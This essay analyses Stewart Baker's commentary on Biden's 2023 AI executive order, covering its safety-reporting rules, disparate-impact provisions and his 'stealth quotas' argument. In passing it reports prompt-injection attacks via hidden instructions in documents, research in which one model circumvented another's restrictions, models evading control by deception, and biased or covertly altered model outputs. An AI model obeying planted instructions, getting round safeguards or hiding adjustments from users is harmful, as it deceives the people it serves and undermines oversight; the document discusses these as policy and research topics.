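# Stewart Baker's criticism of Biden's 2023 AI executive order

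## What the order required and how Baker first judged it

Executive Order 14110 was the Biden administration's main directive on artificial intelligence. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal departments and agencies. It cannot create new powers over private companies, so any requirement it places on them must rest on a law that Congress has already passed. Biden's order covered safety tests for the most capable AI models, visas for AI specialists, patents, labour, consumer protection, civil rights, and the government's own use of AI.

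Stewart Baker (1947–2026) was one of the lawyers who commented on the order in its first days. He was general counsel of the National Security Agency, the US electronic-intelligence service, from 1992 to 1994, and from 2005 to 2009 the first Assistant Secretary for Policy at the Department of Homeland Security, where he built a directorate of 250 people, according to an obituary, AFIO's *Stewart Baker* (2026). Before and after these posts he practised at the Washington firm Steptoe & Johnson, which listed cybersecurity, export controls and government procurement among his fields. From 2013 he also hosted the Cyberlaw Podcast, a roughly weekly discussion of technology law, and published notes on its episodes at Lawfare, a national-security law site, and at the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors.

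Baker's fullest objection to federal AI policy was that correcting bias in algorithms leads to hidden race and gender quotas. He raised it against a 2022 White House document and two privacy bills. He wrote much less about the order itself, and mostly about whether it would change anything.

### Section 4: reports, tests and cloud customers

The safety rules apply to a "dual-use foundation model". Section 3(k) of the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines this as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and uses in a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or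 public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws against many targets; and evading human control by deception. A model with such an ability still meets the definition if it has safeguards, such as refusing questions about nerve agents.

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing such a model or showing an intent to develop one. The company had to describe its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from intruders. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights, the trained parameters that in effect are the model. It also had to report the results of its red-teaming, the deliberate search for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities. NIST, the federal standards agency, was to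 write guidance on this testing. Until it did, companies had to report whatever tests they had already run on biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The section relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and critics soon disputed whether the act authorized these requirements.

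These were reporting duties. Section 4.2 did not require a company to obtain a licence before training a model, and it did not give Commerce the power to stop a release.

A definition based on what a model could be made to do is hard to apply before anyone has tested the model, so section 4.2(b) set numerical thresholds. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines sat in one data centre, had network links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at exactly that peak, a cluster would take about eleven and a half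 days to reach the general threshold and about 17 minutes to reach the biological one. Real clusters run below their peak and would take longer.

In sections 4.2(c) to (e), Biden directed Commerce to propose rules for foreigners who rent American computers. A US cloud provider would have to report any foreign person who used its machines to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious hacking. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. These rules rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president act against foreign threats after declaring a national emergency. A court ruling against the reports required under the Defense Production Act would not, by itself, have affected the cloud rules.

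In their section-by-section summary, *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) describe section 4 as the longest in the order. It is also the section that most clearly put obligations on private companies.

### The civil-rights text

Section 7, headed "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights", mostly required officials to enforce or explain existing laws. On criminal justice, the Attorney General had 90 days to arrange a meeting of the heads of the federal civil-rights offices on discrimination by automated systems, and a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance, crime forecasting and forensic work. On public benefits, the Department of Health and Human Services had to publish a plan, and the Department of Agriculture had to issue guidance, for the state and local offices that use algorithms to run their programmes.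 Much of the required content was ordinary fair procedure, such as the chance to appeal to a human being. Both documents also had to provide for analysis of whether the systems achieve "equitable" outcomes.

Section 7.3 covered the private economy. The Secretary of Labor had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on nondiscrimination in hiring that uses AI. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant-screening software and on digital advertising for housing and credit. The language on lending was softer because the order's definition of "agency" leaves out the independent regulators. Biden "encouraged" the heads of two of them, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to consider requiring the companies they oversee to check their underwriting models, which help decide who gets a loan, for "bias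 or disparities affecting protected groups".

Section 10.1, on the government's own use of AI, went further. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, 150 days to issue guidance setting minimum practices for any federal use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. Subsection (b)(iv) lists practices "derived from" NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to handling AI risks, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document of October 2022 that calls for protection from algorithmic discrimination. The practices include consulting the public, checking data quality, telling people when AI is in use, monitoring deployed systems and offering human review of adverse decisions. They also include "assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination".

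The order names the Blueprint as a source and asks agencies to mitigate disparate impacts. Disparate impact is the legal doctrine under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group disproportionately and lacks an adequate justification. Section 7 usually uses the phrase "unlawful discrimination", under which a practice's justification still matters, but the clause in section 10.1 omits the word "unlawful". Section 3 of the White House text defines 33 terms, but not disparate impact, algorithmic discrimination or equity.

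The clause's limits matter as much as the missing word. The practices applied only "where appropriate", and OMB's guidance had to be consistent with existing law. The guidance bound agencies, so it would affect a private firm only as a supplier to an agency.

OMB published a draft on 1 November 2023, two days after the signing, and took comments until 5 December. Inside Government Contracts' *October 2023 Developments Under President Biden's Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2023) highlighted three of its provisions: agencies were to appoint chief AI officers, remove unnecessary barriers to responsible use of AI, and receive recommendations on managing risk when they buy it. OMB published the final version in March 2024.

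### Baker's verdicts, 24 October to 7 November 2023

Baker's comments on the order come from his notes to three podcast episodes. He wrote the notes in the first person and usually named a guest when reporting that guest's opinion. Many sentences are unattributed, however, and may be either Baker's own view or his summary of what a guest had just explained.

Baker first commented on the order on 24 October, six days before it was signed. Chessie Lockhart, a guest on The Cyberlaw Podcast, expected it to concentrate on government purchases of AI. Baker had just suggested that the administration's first rules on chip exports to China looked like a failure, since officials had to overhaul them within months, and he thought much the same of the plan for AI. In the episode notes, *Administration Fails Forward on China Chip Exports* (2023), he allowed that procurement rules made sense as a symbol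 of good practice. But given the state of the government market for AI, he found it "hard to see them having much bite". In the blog version, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration fails forward on China chip exports*, he added that readers should expect "more in the way of teeth down the road".

This verdict is fairly clearly Baker's own, because it continues a thought he introduces with "I suggest". It also depends on Lockhart's guess about the order's contents, which was only half right. The signed order did include rules affecting government purchasing, in section 10.1. But the reporting requirements in section 4.2 applied to developers whether or not they sold anything to the government, so Baker's doubt that the order would have much effect, as he framed it on 24 October, does not apply to those requirements.

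On 31 October, the day after the signing, another guest, Michael Ellis, presented the order. In the notes at Lawfare, Baker put the word "sweeping" in quotation marks with a mock trademark sign after it. According to the summary, the order "may or may not actually have real impact on the field". That judgement is unattributed and could be Ellis's, Baker's or the conclusion of the conversation. Taken literally, it allows for either outcome. The same notes record that Baker and Scott Shapiro, who was on the programme to discuss his book about hacking, wondered how dangerous AI could be when the most advanced systems got multiplication right only 85% of the time. Their doubt was about whether the country needed safety rules, rather than whether these rules would bind anyone.

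By 7 November the tone had changed. The order was now described in Baker's notes at Lawfare as "surprisingly regulatory", and it "more or less guarantees a flood" of further rules and half-rules for the rest of Biden's term. The panel had lacked the full text on 31 October but had it a week later, and Jim Dempsey, the guest who took listeners through the order this time, added what Baker called "details not available last week when we went live". Baker again did not attribute the key phrase to any speaker. It directly follows the sentence about Dempsey's presentation and may well summarise it, although Baker was content to publish the same words again in The Volokh Conspiracy's *You can't spell INFOSEC without the SEC*.

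The order's text supports the later verdict. Besides the reports and the two sets of cloud rules, section 4.3 told the Secretary of Homeland Security to work NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure such as power and water. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps towards making all or parts of those guidelines mandatory. A short summary of the order could easily miss this route from advice to regulation. In his notes, Baker also accuses the administration of trying to "milk jawboning and public-private partnership". Jawboning is pressure by officials on companies without a legal command. Biden also repeatedly "encouraged" independent regulators to act, which is milder than jawboning because the pressure is on other officials, but is still consistent with a president seeking influence beyond what he could order.

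Many new rules can still leave an industry largely unchanged, so "surprisingly regulatory" does not strictly contradict "may or may not" have an impact. Baker and Dempsey did disagree about procurement. Baker wrote that Dempsey "resists our efforts to mock" the OMB guidance, and Dempsey replied that the guidance would drive federal AI contracting in significant ways.

The order's text supported Dempsey. Section 10.1(d)(ii) gave OMB 180 days from the issue of the guidance to develop a means of making agencies' AI contracts conform to it. Other clauses called for recommendations on applying the minimum practices to AI that agencies buy and on independent checks of vendors' claims. Baker's earlier point about the size of the market still holds, however. Terms in a federal contract change what a vendor does for its other customers only if the vendor builds one product for both and the government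 buys enough to justify the effort. The guidance also exempted AI used in national-security systems, so it did not cover a class of federal buyers. Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* records that OMB replaced the guidance in April 2025, which left little time to see whether it would affect the wider market.

The notes to these three episodes do not discuss the order's equity provisions, which include section 7 and the disparate-impact clause in section 10.1. Each episode ran for between 51 and 60 minutes and the notes give the order only a few sentences apiece, so the subject may have come up on air. Baker was still interested in it. In his notes for 14 November, collected in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Cyberlaw Podcast*, he complains that AI systems overstate how many women and black people sit as judges on the EU's highest court. A year before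 the order, Baker (2022) had written in *Curing Bias or Causing It?* that the Blueprint would end up imposing quotas across much of American life, and section 10.1 draws on that same Blueprint. The notes do not show that he judged the order the same way, though it is easy to infer that he did.

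## Baker's argument that correcting AI bias leads to quotas

Baker first argued that correcting AI bias leads to quotas in *Stealth Quotas*, an October 2022 post on The Volokh Conspiracy. He was criticizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a privacy bill that a House committee had approved almost unanimously. He repeated the argument at a webinar in July 2023, shortly after the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard's race-based admissions. Biden then signed Executive Order 14110, and in 2024 Baker used the argument in posts against a successor bill to the ADPPA, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA).

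The argument has five premises:

1. Official definitions of algorithmic discrimination treat a difference in outcomes between groups as the harm itself.
2. Such differences turn up almost everywhere, and history and individual choice produce them as well as discrimination.
3. A machine-learning system cannot explain its decisions, so critics can judge it only by its outcomes.
4. Developers therefore train the system until its results are roughly proportional to each group's numbers, which makes it less accurate.
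5. They do this before they sell the system, so neither the buyer nor the people it judges can see the adjustment.

Baker's main illustration was an Ivy League college that wants the students most likely to succeed academically. It trains a system on ten years of applications and the grades admitted students later earned. Baker expected the system to predict grades very well, and to pick a disproportionately high number of Asian applicants and a disproportionately low number from other minorities. He argued that the White House would then demand that the designer retrain it until it recommended fewer Asian students. The new system would still find the strongest candidates within each group, but the class would do less well overall, and some applicants would lose a place because of their race. Baker concluded that no retraining could satisfy both individual fairness, which means judging each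 person on their own merits, and group fairness, which means making outcomes proportional.

### When a disparity counts as discrimination

The Blueprint defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Baker noticed the word "unjustified" but claimed the Blueprint allowed no justification in practice, because it also told designers that disparities that could cause meaningful harm "should be mitigated".

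The full text does not support Baker's argument. In the Blueprint's chapter *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections*, the White House asked operators to document each disparity and "a justification for any continued use of the system". If they could not adequately mitigate a disparity, they were to reconsider using the system, but they could still decide to keep it. Baker also treated mitigating a disparity as eliminating it, without justifying that step, and only elimination would require proportional results.

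Baker had some grounds for suspicion. The sentence he quoted makes no exception for justified disparities, and it covers disparities that "violate equity goals", a vaguer standard than the one courts apply. The White House said that its proposals went beyond existing legal protections. It also advised designers against using demographic information directly, but exempted "using a system to counter discrimination". A developer could read that exemption as permission for the adjustments Baker feared.

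In discussing the ADPPA, Baker took "disparate impact" to mean any outcome in which a protected group does not receive benefits in proportion to its numbers. Courts use the term more narrowly. The Supreme Court introduced the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) describes a claim in three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that a practice has a disparate impact on a disadvantaged group. The defendant can then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the same need with less disparate impact.

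Civil-rights lawyers cite these steps to answer the charge of quotas. Their fullest reply was to Donald Trump, who made the same charge in April 2025 when he told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. *Trump's Executive Order*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, points out that a plaintiff must show a "significant" or "substantial" disparity before a court will look further, that the doctrine does not require parity, and that Title VII, the federal employment-discrimination law, bans quotas. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in housing, partly because a statistical disparity alone does not establish liability.

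By 2024 Baker was addressing the doctrine more directly. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congress is Preparing to Restore Quotas in College Admissions*, he acknowledged the business-necessity defence but thought it nearly worthless. He accepted that lifeguards must be able to swim, but argued that few if any other hiring requirements clearly survive a challenge. The Leadership Conference maintains that companies acting in good faith typically have no trouble showing business necessity, but neither it nor Baker supports their claim with a count of cases.

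Baker relied on the law professor Gail Heriot for the premise that disparities are everywhere. Heriot wrote that "everything has a disparate impact on some group". She had promised $10,000 to charity if anyone could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact, and had never had to pay. Her claim is hard to dispute as a statement about statistics. The legal threshold excludes small differences, but many large ones remain.

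Baker's better point was that employers who fear a lawsuit have an incentive to avoid it by hiring a balanced workforce, even if they would have won the case. Justice Harry Blackmun gave a similar warning in 1975, and the Supreme Court quoted it in 1989. A legal defence does little to remove this incentive, because an employer can use it only after being sued.

The risk of being sued by people who lose out under a quota does more to deter employers. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because almost all of those who scored high enough were white and none were black. The Court held that this was intentional discrimination, since the city had no strong basis in evidence to think the exam would make it liable. An employer who adopts a quota to avoid one lawsuit may therefore face another, if the people who lose out can discover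 the quota.

### Testing a system that cannot explain itself

Baker's premise about opacity has wide support, including from people who want more regulation. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that anyone can observe an AI system's results, even though its intent may be impossible to discern. It surveys 75 state and federal bills from January 2022 to September 2024, 44 of which expressly targeted AI bias. About 82% of the bills that focused on discrimination regulated outputs, usually by requiring tests or audits.

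When Baker presented his argument on the podcast in October 2022, the computer-security researcher Nick Weaver replied that AI is a source of "secondhand racism and sexism". According to Baker's notes, Weaver thought this would continue until developers forced algorithms to explain their results. Both men considered opacity a serious problem, but Baker worried that developers would correct the outcomes without understanding them.

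Weaver's objection matters because Baker assumed that the uncorrected system was the accurate one. A system predicts what its training data record, which may not be what its users want to know. The White House gave the example of a healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' needs from the past cost of their care. Black patients generally had less access to care, so less had been spent on them, and the algorithm gave them lower scores than white patients with similar numbers of chronic conditions. Researchers proposed predicting active chronic conditions or avoidable future costs instead, which reduces the disparity and also predicts patients' needs more accurately.

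Baker did not object to corrections of this kind. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth quotas take a big step back in Congress*, he wrote that early face-recognition software had trouble with darker skin, and that better cameras, lighting and training data had largely solved the problem. His college example is harder to answer this way, because grades are what his imagined college wants to predict.

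Researchers can also test an opaque system without comparing group totals. Baker discussed one such test in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adventures in AI alignment* (2023). Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had written 70 hypothetical decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and put them to the company's model Claude 2.0 as yes-or-no questions. They varied the age, race and gender of the person in each case, which produced 9,450 prompts, and measured how likely the model was to give the favourable answer. Because the rest of each case stayed the same, this tested individual fairness without anyone having to decide what share of loans each group should receive.

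Without special instructions, the model favoured women and non-white people over otherwise identical white men, and younger people over those above 60. Telling it not to discriminate, or that discrimination was illegal, greatly reduced these effects. Baker summarised the finding as "severe bias against older white men" and added that the bias that remained after the instructions was against the same group.

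Baker was right about the direction of the bias, but "severe" was his own word, and the researchers found these patterns only in some settings. They also estimated the effects of age, race and gender separately, so "older white men" combines three results. The bias against older people would have harmed older black women too. The study supports Baker's suspicion that a model can favour the groups that anti-bias policy aims to protect, but it does not show that anyone trained Claude towards a quota. It also tested a 2023 model that Anthropic has long since replaced.

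### The cost in accuracy

At the July 2023 webinar, excerpted in Legal Insurrection's *Discrimination By Algorithm*, Baker explained how training could produce a quota. A system learns from feedback on which answers are right. If it picks the candidate most likely to succeed, but the trainer wants more people from another group, the trainer marks the answer wrong. After enough repetitions, the system recommends the desired proportions. It then presents its choices as the best candidates, with no sign that they are only the best "within the constraint".

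Developers do have such techniques. Baker cited the McKinsey Global Institute, which had recommended "fairness constraints" either during training or on a model's finished predictions. After the US government sued Meta in 2022 over the delivery of housing advertisements on Facebook, the company agreed to add a second system that rebalances the audience for each advertisement. Meta was adjusting outputs until they better matched the eligible population, although it was distributing advertisements rather than jobs or places.

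Baker's most vivid example was Google's Gemini, which produced black and Asian soldiers when users asked for pictures of German troops in the 1940s. In *Google's Gemini Tells Us Exactly What's Wrong with Silicon Valley*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, he called these results "image diversity quotas" and argued that they were deliberate. He wrote there that Google had secretly edited users' prompts, but a few months later he blamed Gemini's training. The episode shows that a large developer was willing to alter results to increase diversity without telling its users. It is weaker evidence about hiring or lending, where an AI system's errors would harm particular applicants and, as Baker pointed out, would be much harder to spot.

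Researchers have challenged the assumption that reducing a disparity must reduce accuracy. Black and colleagues start from "model multiplicity", the finding that many different models can perform a task equally well. Two models may each classify eight out of ten people correctly but misclassify different people, so that one selects far more men than women and the other does not. A developer can train several models and choose the least discriminatory of the accurate ones. An independent monitor of Upstart, which uses machine learning to decide on loans, found less discriminatory models that performed comparably to the original. By 2024 a range of federal and state regulators had told firms to search for such models, according to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024).

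These searches have limits. As Black and colleagues acknowledge, a model that makes few errors leaves little room to redistribute them, so a large disparity may survive. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, studied how soon the gains run out. They measured disparity as the difference between two groups' selection rates, and repeatedly retrained models on public credit and housing data. A firm should stop, on their rule, when

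*b* × (expected reduction in disparity from one more model) ≤ *c*,

where *b* is the value of a unit of reduction and *c* is the cost of training a model. After about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. Some reduction may therefore be free, but retraining alone will often stop well short of proportional results. The experiments did not cover hiring.

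Baker could object that choosing a model for its group results still means choosing based on race or sex. But multiplicity complicates his idea of individual fairness. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) explains that two models with the same overall accuracy can make conflicting predictions about the same person. If one model accepts an applicant and the other rejects them, the applicant has no obvious claim to be judged by the first. Baker's complaint is much stronger when a developer knowingly gives up accuracy to reach a target.

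### Hidden adjustments and the retreat of the 2024 bill

The "stealth" in Baker's phrase arises because some companies build algorithms and others use them. A vendor can train a quota into its product and certify the product as free of bias. The buyer may not know what the vendor did, and Baker thought many large institutions would prefer not to know, since they care more about avoiding accusations of discrimination than about choosing the very best people. A hidden quota would also weaken the deterrent in *Ricci*, because an applicant rejected by an algorithm would have little reason to suspect a quota, whereas the New Haven firefighters knew that the city had discarded their exam.

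In the Blueprint, the White House called for openness, asking for independent evaluation and for reports on disparity tests and mitigation that the public could read "whenever possible". Readers could learn from such reports that a vendor had adjusted its system, but a particular applicant would not learn from them that they had lost a place because of the adjustment.

APRA supported Baker's argument better than the Blueprint had. He read the bill as requiring organisations to reduce the risk of disparate impact from their algorithms, with no business-necessity defence, so that even a spreadsheet ranking lifeguards by swimming time would need correction. Its ban on discrimination also exempted self-testing to prevent discrimination and efforts to "diversify" a pool of applicants or customers. Baker expected institutions to use those exemptions as legal cover for quotas.

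The bill's drafters soon dropped the disparate-impact language, but their second draft still required organisations to assess and mitigate harm to groups. The third draft dropped all the provisions on algorithmic discrimination, as Baker reported in *Stealth Quotas Bite the Dust* on The Volokh Conspiracy. He was certain that committee members and staff had been changing the bill in response to his posts. The drafters had not explained the first change, so his account of their motives rests largely on the timing and his own word.

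Between the second and third drafts, Baker proposed an amendment that would have banned developers from using race, sex or other protected characteristics to affect an algorithm's outcomes, except where necessary to remedy proven discrimination that had distorted the data. Even then, users would have had to identify and notify the people who lost out. As worded, the ban would probably have applied even when no accuracy was lost, such as when a developer chose one of two equally accurate models because it had a smaller racial disparity.

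### One hundred places

The two sides differ widely in a simple case where 600 people from group A and 400 from group B apply for 100 places.

| Method | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by score | 80 | 20 | 13.3% | 5.0% | 38% |
| Meeting the four-fifths guideline | 65 | 35 | 10.8% | 8.8% | 81% |
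| Proportional result | 60 | 40 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100% |

The four-fifths guideline comes from rules that federal agencies issued for employers in 1978, which generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ranking by score falls far short of that threshold, and a split of 65 and 35 is the smallest change that meets it.

Baker can point out that this change takes places from 15 people in group A and gives them to people with lower scores. A proportional result would move 20 places, so the guideline goes three-quarters of the way to a quota. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cutoffs by race on employment tests, so an employer could not openly set a lower pass mark for one race, which makes a hidden adjustment more tempting.

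But missing the guideline does not by itself break the law. An employer could keep the 80 and 20 if the scores measured something it needed and no equally good alternative produced a smaller gap. Suppose a second, equally accurate model would admit 72 and 28. Group B's selection rate would be 7%, against 12% for group A, which still fails the guideline. The employer could defend that gap if it adopted the second model, but could lose in court if it refused to. The law therefore gives it a reason to move to 72 and 28. Only fear of a lawsuit or a preference for balance would lead it to go to 65 and 35 or beyond.

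### Does the argument fit the order?

Baker did not apply this argument to Executive Order 14110 by name in any of these posts. He came closest in 2024, while the order was in force, in the post that proposed his amendment. He wrote that the Biden administration was "pursuing multiple anti-bias initiatives" and that many such measures, along with state laws and ethical codes, would have the same "quota-driving impact" as APRA. He may well have meant to include the order, but the application below is inferred from his argument and the order's text.

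Section 7 of the order is mostly limited to "unlawful discrimination", so Baker's claim that officials allowed no justification would not apply to most of it. His point about incentives would still apply, because new federal guidance on hiring or tenant screening could make companies more worried about lawsuits.

Section 7 also cites an earlier Biden order, the *Executive Order on Further Advancing Racial Equity and Support for Underserved Communities* (2023), which defines algorithmic discrimination in nearly the same words as the Blueprint, including "unjustified". It defines equity as the "treatment of all individuals in a fair, just, and impartial manner", which is close to Baker's ideal of individual fairness, but it also calls for "equitable outcomes". Biden used the same phrase in section 7.2 of the AI order, on public benefits. The quota argument is weaker for those benefits, because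 when everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to a benefit, correcting an unjust denial to one person does not take a place from another.

The disparate-impact clause in section 10.1, which draws on the Blueprint, is the closest match to what Baker attacked. Upturn (2023), a civil-rights group, welcomed the testing that OMB proposed in its draft guidance under this section. It cited tests that had found ways to reduce pronounced racial disparities in the models the tax authority uses to choose whom to audit. Whether such a fix amounts to a quota depends on how it works. Correcting a model that wrongly flags black taxpayers makes audits more accurate, whereas setting each group's share of audits would be what Baker feared. The clause would allow such corrections and does not clearly exclude set shares, although agencies still had to obey existing law. The order (Federal Register, 2023)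 also mentions independent checks of vendors' claims, which could expose a hidden adjustment if the evaluators looked for one.

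## Safety testing, national security and the limits of presidential power

Baker's views on the order's safety rules are scattered through his podcast notes. He thought advanced AI might prove catastrophically dangerous, but he doubted that the proposed regulations would reduce the danger. He also took seriously a Republican argument that Biden had no legal power to impose the order's main safety rules. Most of Baker's doubts about safety regulation concerned other proposals, so applying them to the order is an inference.

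### How dangerous Baker thought AI was

The day after Biden signed the order, Baker and Scott Shapiro commented on AI's 85% success rate at multiplication. This was Baker's most dismissive comment on the danger, but his earlier notes suggest that he thought the safety rules addressed a real problem.

On 11 April 2023, Baker (2023) was sure, in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, that the most ambitious AI projects raised "a potential existential issue", meaning a possible threat to humanity's survival. The next month, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began warning of such risks. Mark MacCarthy, a regular guest who favoured regulating technology companies, called them a fantasy, and Baker answered that they were "a real concern", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *How worried should we be about "existential" AI risk?* In June, MacCarthy dismissed a warning from AI researchers as a distraction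 from copyright, privacy, fraud and competition. In the notes to the June episode of Lawfare's *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, Baker was "utterly flummoxed" that people on the left insisted existential threats were not worth discussing.

He had also considered how the harm might come about. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay against AI regulation in June 2023, and Baker found it fairly persuasive until Andreessen claimed that AI could stop bad people from misusing AI. Baker replied, in the notes collected by My Podcast Data, that nobody uses more encryption to stop the crimes that encryption makes possible. In September, seven weeks before their conversation about multiplication, he and Shapiro discussed attacks in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI model will read and obey. Shapiro pointed out that some tools let models act through other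 programs, such as Excel and Outlook, so these attacks could have real-world consequences. Baker wrote that people defending against them would need to be very well paid.

The multiplication remark was therefore probably a jibe at AI hype rather than Baker's settled view. It was a weak argument even in 2023. A system does not need to multiply long numbers to help a novice grow a pathogen or to find a flaw in widely used software, and it can use a calculator for any multiplication it does need. The premise is also long out of date, since AI systems now solve famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

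Baker began to question the reasoning himself within four months. In February 2024, Amazon reported that a text-to-speech model had gained unexpected skills once its training set was large enough. According to The Cyberlaw Podcast (2024), Baker and Paul Rosenzweig speculated that a model trained on enough different tasks might learn to generalize and get better at learning new ones. If so, a system's failure at a task would be poor evidence that its successor will fail too. Baker advised listeners to take the speculation "with a grain of salt" because it came from lawyers.

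Baker opened his notes of 2 April 2024, published on The Volokh Conspiracy as *Taking AI Existential Risk Seriously*, with the danger of an AI catastrophe. He complained that surprisingly many people saw no reason to worry about one. He thought some were looking for a clever opinion and many feared that talk about the end of the world would distract from face recognition. To counter such views, he recommended the Gladstone report, which the State Department had commissioned in November 2022 from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm. The firm interviewed more than 200 people working in and around AI, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, and warned of risks comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. The interviews can show that many people close to the technology were worried, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

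Baker found the report's account of the danger "more persuasive than the report's prescriptions for avoiding disaster through regulation". He did not explain in his notes which prescriptions he doubted or why. One proposal was a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* predicted that chip companies would fight such a limit by asking how anyone could know that a given amount of computation made a model dangerous. That question is less damaging to Biden's order, which used computing thresholds only to decide who had to report. A threshold set too low would have meant unnecessary paperwork for a developer, whereas a cap set too low would stop it from building the model.

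### Whether safety rules would help

Baker distrusted the phrase "AI safety" because he associated it with the content moderation departments of technology companies, which he accused of ideological purges. In April 2023 he called an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development "hardly persuasive", especially when safety seemed to be mostly about "stamping out bad pronouns". This suspicion does not fit the tests that the order singled out, such as tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or replicate itself.

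Baker was also unenthusiastic about the larger plans being discussed in Congress. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators in May 2023 that a new agency should license large AI models, Baker compared him to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who had also courted regulators. A month later, Baker was sceptical of Senator Chuck Schumer's plan for a bipartisan regulatory programme within months. According to Lawfare, he suggested that anyone worried that the EU or China was ahead in regulating AI did not understand what the race was about.

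Baker's most interesting objection, made on 5 December 2023, concerned a set of principles for building security into AI systems rather than the order. Britain had drafted the principles, and an ad hoc group of countries had adopted them. Baker complained that AI users hardly needed special security rules, because the threats to them were "largely unformed". He wrote that governments really seemed to want "not security for users but security from users", which he considered a complete break with the technology policy of earlier decades. Maury Shenk, who was presenting the story with Paul Stephan, disagreed with Baker about the need for rules.

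The order's reporting duties covered both security in the ordinary sense, which protects a model from intruders, and tests for help with biological weapons, which treat the user as the threat. Baker's phrase accurately describes the duty to report such tests, but it is not an argument against that duty. He had already rejected Andreessen's assurance that AI would stop people from misusing AI, and anyone who rejects it has a reason to want some protection from users.

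Baker's claim that the threats were unformed can also support testing. In September 2023 he had written that the way to fix security problems in AI was "by first imagining the hack and then designing the defense". Red-teaming is an organised way of imagining the hack. A week after his complaint about the British principles, Baker welcomed research in which one AI model found ways around another's restrictions, making the job 25 times faster, because he disliked the political correctness of chatbots. But the same finding supports the order's decision to count a model as dangerous even if its developer had added safeguards, since a user might remove them just as easily.

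My Podcast Data's collection of the notes, which runs to April 2024 with some episodes missing, contains no comment by Baker on the order's biological provisions or on its checks by cloud providers. His closest comment is from March 2023, seven months before the order, when the administration was planning cybersecurity rules for cloud companies. Baker wondered whether there was "a bit of bait and switch", since officials seemed at least as interested in catching hackers as in improving defences. The cloud rule that Commerce proposed on 29 January 2024 had a similar purpose. According to Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024), it carried out both the AI order and a 2021 order on malicious hacking from abroad. Baker's suspicion would apply to this rule too, but because it openly requires cloud companies to identify foreign customers, it is not much of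 a bait and switch.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Republicans objected early to the legal basis of the reporting duties. At a House hearing in December 2023, Energy and Commerce Committee chair Cathy McMorris Rodgers called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent because he had not used it to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor factories, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Her complaint concerned his priorities more than his powers. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) reports that by late January 2024, technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were attacking the reporting duties together.

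On 30 January, Baker (2024) described in *The Cyberlaw Podcast* "a very plausible Republican plan" to attack the order by arguing that the act "simply doesn't authorize what the order calls for". It is unclear from his wording whether he had reached that conclusion himself or was summarising the Republicans' case, but he at least took the case seriously.

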